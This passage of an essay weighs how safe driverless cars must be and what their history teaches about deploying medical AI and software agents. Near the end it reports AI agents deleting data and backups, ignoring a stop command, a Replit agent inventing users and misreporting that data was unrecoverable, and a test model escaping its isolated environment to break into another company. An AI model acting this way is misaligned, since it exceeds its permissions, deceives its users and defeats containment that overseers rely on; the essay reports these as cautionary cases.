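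The comparison with drug trials is a good reminder that delay also leads to deaths. But patients in a trial agree to take part, researchers assign the treatment at random, and the drug stays the same afterwards, whereas a driverless car's software keeps changing. A trial's results apply best to patients like those who took part, just as Waymo's record applies best to city streets in mild weather.

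State highway safety officials complain of a double standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, says people have expected the cars to be "flawless" while accepting human drivers who kill more than 36,000 Americans a year. He wants the standard to be "progress, not perfection". The experiments partly support the complaint, because people demand more of a machine than of an equally safe human. But most do not demand perfection. In Shariff and colleagues' last experiment, the average participant wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, compared with 68% for a human taxi driver.

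In 2017, a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, which it called a "positive balance of risks". If they meet that condition, it said, the harm that engineers cannot avoid is no reason to keep them off the road. The commission also thought that introducing the cars could be an ethical duty if it would reduce harm. But it rejected offsetting one victim against another, so it did not treat total harm as the only consideration. It did not specify how much safer than human drivers the cars should be.

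Philip Koopman says a positive balance is only one of several requirements. Koopman and Widen argue that a company must also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, follow industry safety standards and address fairness. On this view, a fleet with an excellent average safety record could still be unacceptable.

### The average driver or a careful one

Whether self-driving cars achieve a "positive balance" depends on which drivers they replace. According to Koopman (2024), a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old, and deaths per mile differ by a factor of 3.4 between American states.

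The average for all human drivers, including drunk drivers, is the right baseline for estimating how many people self-driving cars spare from harm, because pedestrians have to share the road with whoever is driving.

The argument for holding self-driving cars to the standard of a sober, attentive driver rests on what people are legally allowed to do. Nobody may drive drunk, and a bad driver cannot keep a licence by pointing out that drunk drivers are worse. If the standard included illegal driving, a company could profit from other people's crimes by deploying cars that drive worse than the law requires of humans.

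The choice between average and careful drivers as the benchmark matters most for a car that is only slightly safer than average. If careful drivers crash at two thirds of the average rate, as Goodall estimates, a car that crashes 20% less often than average would crash 20% more often than careful drivers. A car that crashes 82% less often than average would crash 73% less often than careful drivers. Waymo therefore meets both benchmarks for injuries, but a less safe competitor might only beat average drivers.

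Regulators could compare driverless cars with the average driver to estimate the benefit to a city, but require them to be at least as safe as a careful driver to get a permit. Rejecting a car that falls between the two standards would sacrifice some benefit, but the loss is small if safer driverless cars are already available.

### Moving risk from one group to another

If driverless cars reduced total injuries but injured more cyclists, the cyclists could fairly object that they were bearing more risk so that other people could be safer. Koopman's rule is to avoid increasing any group's risk and to make an extra effort to protect vulnerable groups.

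The result of applying the rule depends on how people define the groups. A child might face ten units of traffic risk a year, nine from crossing ordinary streets and one from crossing in front of a school bus. If driverless cars cut the first risk by 80% and triple the second, the child's total falls from 10 to 4.8. Children as a group are safer, but children crossing at school buses are in more danger. The child has less reason to object to the cars as a whole than the tripled risk alone would suggest, but still has good reason to want the fault fixed.

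The objection is stronger when the people who bear the extra risk get few of the benefits. Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of 74 incidents between driverless cars and San Francisco's fire department happened in the Tenderloin, a poor district. This does not show that the cars drove worse there, because they have more chances to get in the way in a district with more emergencies. But residents bear the delays whatever the cause, and they may be unlikely to use the service. Batur and Pendyala found that people in the highest-income households were nearly four times as likely to have ridden in a self-driving car as those in the lowest-income households.

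A strict ban on increasing anyone's risk would have ruled out early airbags. Driverless cars could improve while in use, as airbags did, provided someone measures the harm to each group and the company has to act on the results. There is currently no clear evidence that Waymo's cars injure any group of road users more often than human drivers do, though there is little independent evidence on cyclists.

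### Deaths that a competent driver would have avoided

An attentive driver would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Some people feel that such a death is worse than one nobody could have prevented. The experiments on blame fit this view, since Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed both humans and machines most for mistakes in simple situations.

Giving avoidable deaths extra weight does not necessarily favour human drivers, though, because they cause so many of these deaths. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people, including 70 whom a competent driver would have spared, while driverless cars would kill 20, all avoidably. If each avoidable death counts double, the human total is 170 and the driverless total is 40. The extra weight can reverse the result only if driverless cars cause more avoidable deaths than the drivers they replace.

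People may also object to being harmed by a machine that is meant to make them safer. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment on "betrayal aversion" in which people chose between two vaccines. One had a 2% chance of not working, while the other had a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. People were willing to choose the first, although it left them at greater risk overall. The preference is understandable, but a government that followed it would allow more people to come to harm.

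In Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman defines negligent driving as decisions that would be reckless or unreasonable if a human made them. His objection to it does not depend on giving some deaths extra weight. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients still may not operate drunk, and that record is no defence if a patient dies. Likewise, a company whose cars prevent many injuries still has a duty to fix a known fault and to compensate anyone they hurt.

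This is a strong argument for holding companies responsible but a weaker one for keeping the cars off the road, because the human drivers who replaced them would also injure some people through negligence.

### Consent

Passengers choose to ride in a driverless car, but pedestrians and other drivers don't choose to share the road with one. This is a weak objection to driverless cars in particular, because those people never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, and giving every pedestrian a veto would rule out all cars.

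One point in favour of human driving is that most adults drive, so they impose roughly the same kind of risk on others that they accept from them, and they share in the benefits. A driverless fleet imposes risk on others to benefit a company and its customers, and only about one in twenty Americans has ever been a customer. But this argument leaves out children and others who cannot drive. They already bear the risk of human driving without imposing it on anyone, and they have the most to gain from safer cars.

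*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) argues that once safer driverless cars are available at a similar cost, people may have to reconsider whether human driving is permissible. A pedestrian who never agreed to the risk from either kind of car could reasonably prefer the one less likely to hit them.

Nobody can get individual consent from everyone on a street, so the realistic substitute is a political decision. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, says the main ethical issue is who decides that a car is safe enough, and on what data. In the American YouGov poll, 51% of people opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31% supported it. Some of that opposition probably rests on mistaken beliefs about crash rates, which is a reason to publish better data before people decide. Excluding people from the decision over such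 mistakes would be hard to justify, because they may also care about jobs, traffic or who controls their streets.

People might still want a say in how AI is used in transport even if they were better informed. Three in four adults in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have that say, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were about as likely to think so as people who had not.

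## What the case can teach about deploying other imperfect AI

Doctors, software developers and legislators face similar choices about other AI systems. Many of them cite driverless cars as a precedent but disagree about what it shows.

### What engineers have taken from driverless cars

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised NHTSA on safety, drew five lessons for AI in general in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, published in 2023:

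- Automation moves human error from the driving seat to the code.
- It is hard to predict how AI will fail.
- Statistical guesses are no substitute for judgement when information is missing.
- Models need constant maintenance because the world changes.
- A failure can disrupt everything around the system, as when a stopped car blocks a street.

Her best example of the maintenance problem is a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. A model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected lidar data that showed the true position. The same problem could affect a fleet that moves to a city with different buses, or software that analyzes medical scans when a hospital buys a new scanner.

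Some of her evidence is now out of date. She wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but Teoh and colleagues later found no such excess for Waymo. Her warning about disruption has held up better. Two years before San Francisco's power cut stranded Waymo's cars, she described a cluster of 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to remote staff. She said that AI should need permits and have defined operating boundaries, and that a ban or even a pause would be irresponsible.

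Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, used the phrase "march of nines" to explain why progress took so long in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before.

By Waymo's figures, human drivers complete about 99.9996% of miles without an injury crash, and its cars complete about 99.99993%. A demonstration ride is too short to reveal this difference, since even ten flawless miles are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 26% per mile. Karpathy had a perfect ride in a Waymo in about 2014, six years before the company opened its service to the public.

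Patel objected to applying this history to other AI. He argued that much of the time spent developing self-driving cars went into teaching them to recognise their surroundings, and that newer models already have much of that general understanding. He added that another copy of a program costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that software is much easier to change and spread than anything physical, but he doubted that general models had closed all the gaps. He also thought serious software needed as many nines of reliability as driving, because one security mistake could expose hundreds of millions of people's records.

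Karpathy's rule is about the work each nine takes, not the years, so a field that improves quickly could add nines much faster than driving did. But high accuracy can also hide erratic behaviour. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models from early 2024 to mid-2026 as agents, giving each the same task five times. They also reworded the instructions and made some of the software tools fail.

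One of their measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth is also 90% accurate, but it scores 1. The second agent is easier to use safely because people can learn which task not to give it.

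Rabanser and colleagues found that the accuracy of AI agents had risen much faster than their overall reliability. The newest models broke fewer rules and their confidence estimates were more accurate, but their results still varied from one attempt to the next. The study covered only two sets of tasks, one of them a customer-service test with 26 usable cases, so its findings may not apply to other work.

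### How scan readers and software agents compare with cars

Several features of driving make gradual deployment easier. The table compares driving with AI that reads medical scans and with a general software agent that can edit files, send messages and spend money.

| Feature of driving | AI that reads medical scans | General software agent |
|---|---|---|
| People can count the harm | Mostly, though some errors take months or years to appear | Often not |
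| A human baseline exists | Yes | For some tasks |
| One error usually harms few people | Yes | Not if it controls a shared system |
| Operating conditions can widen gradually | Yes, by disease, scanner and hospital | Yes for its permissions, less so for its tasks |
| The system can often stop safely | Yes, if a radiologist is available | Sometimes |
| A regulator can order repairs | Yes, for regulated medical devices | Only in some uses |

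A crash is obvious within seconds, but a missed tumour may go unnoticed for months. Each missed tumour harms one patient, as the table shows, but software shared across hospitals can repeat the same error in many patients. Suppose the software reads 10,000 scans a day, and a bad update makes it miss one tumour in every 1,000 scans. If follow-up takes six months to reveal the fault, about 1,800 patients will have a missed tumour by then.

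Medical harm is even harder to attribute outside scan reading. KevinMD's *AI in medicine vs aviation* (2026) argues that transport comparisons mislead because poor access, mistrust, fear or lack of money also cause care to fail. For example, an accurate scan reading does not help a patient who cannot afford treatment.

AI that reads medical scans can be compared with a good human baseline, since radiologists can read the same images and biopsies can later show who was right. Topol (2026) says in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* that randomised trials have confirmed that AI interprets medical images more accurately. Waymo's safety record, by contrast, does not come from randomised trials.

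For other medical tasks, the choice of benchmark can mislead, as it did with Cruise. Medical Economics describes a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did in a test of 56 cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The result shows the system is good at hard cases, but a hospital would want to compare it with doctors who can look things up.

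Software agents rarely have a baseline like either of these. Nobody counts, for example, how many databases human programmers delete per million tasks. Agents also do more work in less time than people. If an agent made one serious mistake every seven years it ran, 10,000 copies would together make about four a day.

The damage from one of those mistakes depends on what the agent can access. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes an Amazon coding tool that caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. In another case, an agent made by Replit deleted 1,206 records, invented 4,000 users to cover the damage and wrongly told its user that the data could not be recovered. An agent that can alter records makes its failures harder to count and investigate, unless a system outside its control keeps a separate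 log.

### Widening the limits and stopping safely

Medicine already has something like operating conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*). A hospital can start with one kind of scan and add others. But Morgan (2026) warns in *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* that the FDA relaxed its guidance in January 2026, so many tools that suggest diagnoses could reach clinics without FDA review.

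Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel propose licensing medical AI in stages that closely resemble California's permit stages for self-driving cars. As Bergman explains to Penn LDI, a health policy institute, an AI that treats patients would first have to score at least as well as the median human on medical licensing exams. Clinicians would then supervise it and review its cases before it could get a renewable licence for a limited set of tasks. The supervised stage matters most, because passing an exam, like passing a driving test, is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person. Bergman also wants each hospital to test the AI on its own patients, since a vendor's good results may not carry over.

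For agents, permissions are a better boundary than geography. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* sets out four stages: the agent only makes suggestions, drafts work for a person to approve, acts within checks, or acts alone. A company can also give an agent a copy of a database, or let it read data but not delete it. Limiting the tasks is harder, because users can ask a general agent for almost anything. Rabanser and colleagues found that just rewording an instruction made many models do worse, so an agent can encounter unfamiliar inputs without anyone noticing, whereas a car's position on a map is much easier to check.

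An AI that reads medical scans can stop by declining to answer and passing the image to a radiologist. That is safe if the radiologist is not already overloaded. Overload was the weakness of Waymo's remote assistance during the power cut. Wachter says in KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026) that his hospital in San Francisco cannot hire radiologists fast enough.

Stopping a software agent may leave a job half done, and the command to stop may not work. Tech Policy Press describes a Meta researcher whose agent kept deleting her email after she used her phone to tell it to stop. But people can often restore software from a backup. Waymo's software chief, Srikanth Thirumalai, drew this contrast when he told Axios that there is no "refresh" in physical AI. Backups don't help if the agent can delete them too. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's database and all its backups, according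 to *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026).

Repairs also depend on who controls the software. The FDA can order a recall of a dangerous medical device. A developer can quickly correct an agent that runs on its own servers but cannot force an update on downloaded copies of a model.

### The case for deploying sooner

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer argue in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* that delay causes deaths that nobody counts. Congress failed to pass two bills in 2017 that would have set national rules for driverless cars, and more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but they call the people killed by excessive caution an "invisible graveyard." They see the same danger in the more than 1,500 AI proposals before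 American legislatures, and they want states to stop regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

Their principle is sound, but the 278,000 deaths are a poor measure of how many lives those bills would have saved. If driverless cars had done 1% of the country's driving in those years, with 82% fewer deaths per mile, they would have saved about 2,300 people. One per cent is about 33 billion miles a year, or 120 times Waymo's entire driverless mileage to June 2026. Waymo did not open to the public until 2020, and a federal law in 2017 probably would not have made the technology ready much sooner.

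Frazier and Thierer also want "real-world results" to guide policy. But someone has to collect those results, and for driverless cars that took a federal order to report crashes.

In *A Vision for Healthcare AI in America*, Caliri and Kennedy use Waymo's growth to argue for faster adoption of AI in medicine. They cite the fact that a language model passed a medical licensing exam more than three years earlier as proof that the technology is ready. But passing an exam is closer to Karpathy's flawless demonstration ride than to Waymo's crash record, because it doesn't show how often the system fails in regular use.

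*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel and Khosla, 2026) argues that AI already equals or beats physicians at five mental tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing, and that once AI alone is consistently better, a human who corrects it will tend to make the results worse. Khosla discloses an investment in a medical start-up, though doctors supervise that company's AI. The American Medical Association disagrees, insisting in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors must stay in the loop.

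Uber's distracted operator in Tempe was a poor safeguard, which offers some support for Emanuel and Khosla. But she had seconds to act, whereas a doctor reviewing a treatment plan may have hours. Emanuel also helped write the licensing proposal, and he told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that AI doctors will inevitably make mistakes. Someone who expects AI to work best on its own can therefore still want human supervision to be removed in stages, as the AI proves reliable.

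### The case for a slow, supervised start

Wachter draws the opposite lesson from the same cars. He rides in a Waymo about once a week and trusts it, but he emphasises that Waymo's cars first drove millions of miles with a person watching. He fears that if a medical AI killed someone before the public had learned to trust such systems, the backlash could set the field back five years. He would start with low-risk work such as writing up notes, and he cites Cruise as a warning. Advisor Perspectives' *Slow Steady Waymo Winning Self Driving Race* (2024) likewise cites Waymo's lead over its rivals as evidence for AI companies that caution can succeed.

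Waymo's history fits this view, but Waymo is only one successful company. It also started early, had a very rich parent company and used more kinds of sensor than some rivals, so caution may not be the main reason for its record. The history doesn't show how much caution was necessary, either. Cruise's collapse did not stop Waymo. Waymo's injury rate was low from early on, so it could perhaps have expanded sooner with little extra risk.

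The two lessons conflict less than their supporters suggest. Waymo released its cars before they were perfect, but not everywhere at once. The supporters mostly disagree about who should bear the burden of proof before a system has a track record. A hospital can largely avoid this problem with software that reads medical scans by running it in the background and comparing its answers with the radiologists' before anyone relies on it. An AI agent can similarly practise on a copy of a company's systems, though the copy will not include the customers, suppliers and attackers the agent will later deal with.

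### Harms that are rare, very large or deliberate

Average death rates are useful for judging self-driving cars because even a terrible crash kills only people nearby. Suppose instead that an AI system saves 1,000 lives a year, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills two million. On average, these disasters would kill 2,000 people a year, twice as many as the system saves. Yet the system would have a 99% chance of getting through its first ten years without a disaster, and its record would then look excellent. It would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

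Aviation regulators face a smaller version of this problem. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which nobody can check by flying a new aircraft until it fails. Engineers instead analyse how each part could fail and add backups, which is much harder to do with a large neural network.

Accident statistics also can't predict the effects of deliberate harm. A crash rate describes the situations that cars happen to meet, but an attacker searches for the situation that the software handles worst. If an agent mishandles one instruction in a million and receives 1,000 ordinary instructions a day, it will fail about once every three years on average. Someone who discovers that instruction can make it fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues tested only accidental faults and natural variation, so even a perfect score on their measures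 would not show that an agent could resist attack. People have stopped Waymo's cars by placing traffic cones on them, which is a nuisance, but we cannot tell from the company's injury figures what would happen if someone took control of the whole fleet.

Some AI systems can also deliberately cause harm that nobody asked for. Raghavan and Schneier describe a hacking test in July 2026 in which an unreleased OpenAI model left its isolated environment and broke into another company's systems to steal the answers. Testing is therefore not always the safe stage that the lesson about supervised testing assumes. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, but it could only hit someone in its path, whereas the OpenAI model could reach a company that had no part in the test. For systems like this, outsiders may need protection before the first trial, through limits on what the model can connect to and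 checks by people who did not build it.
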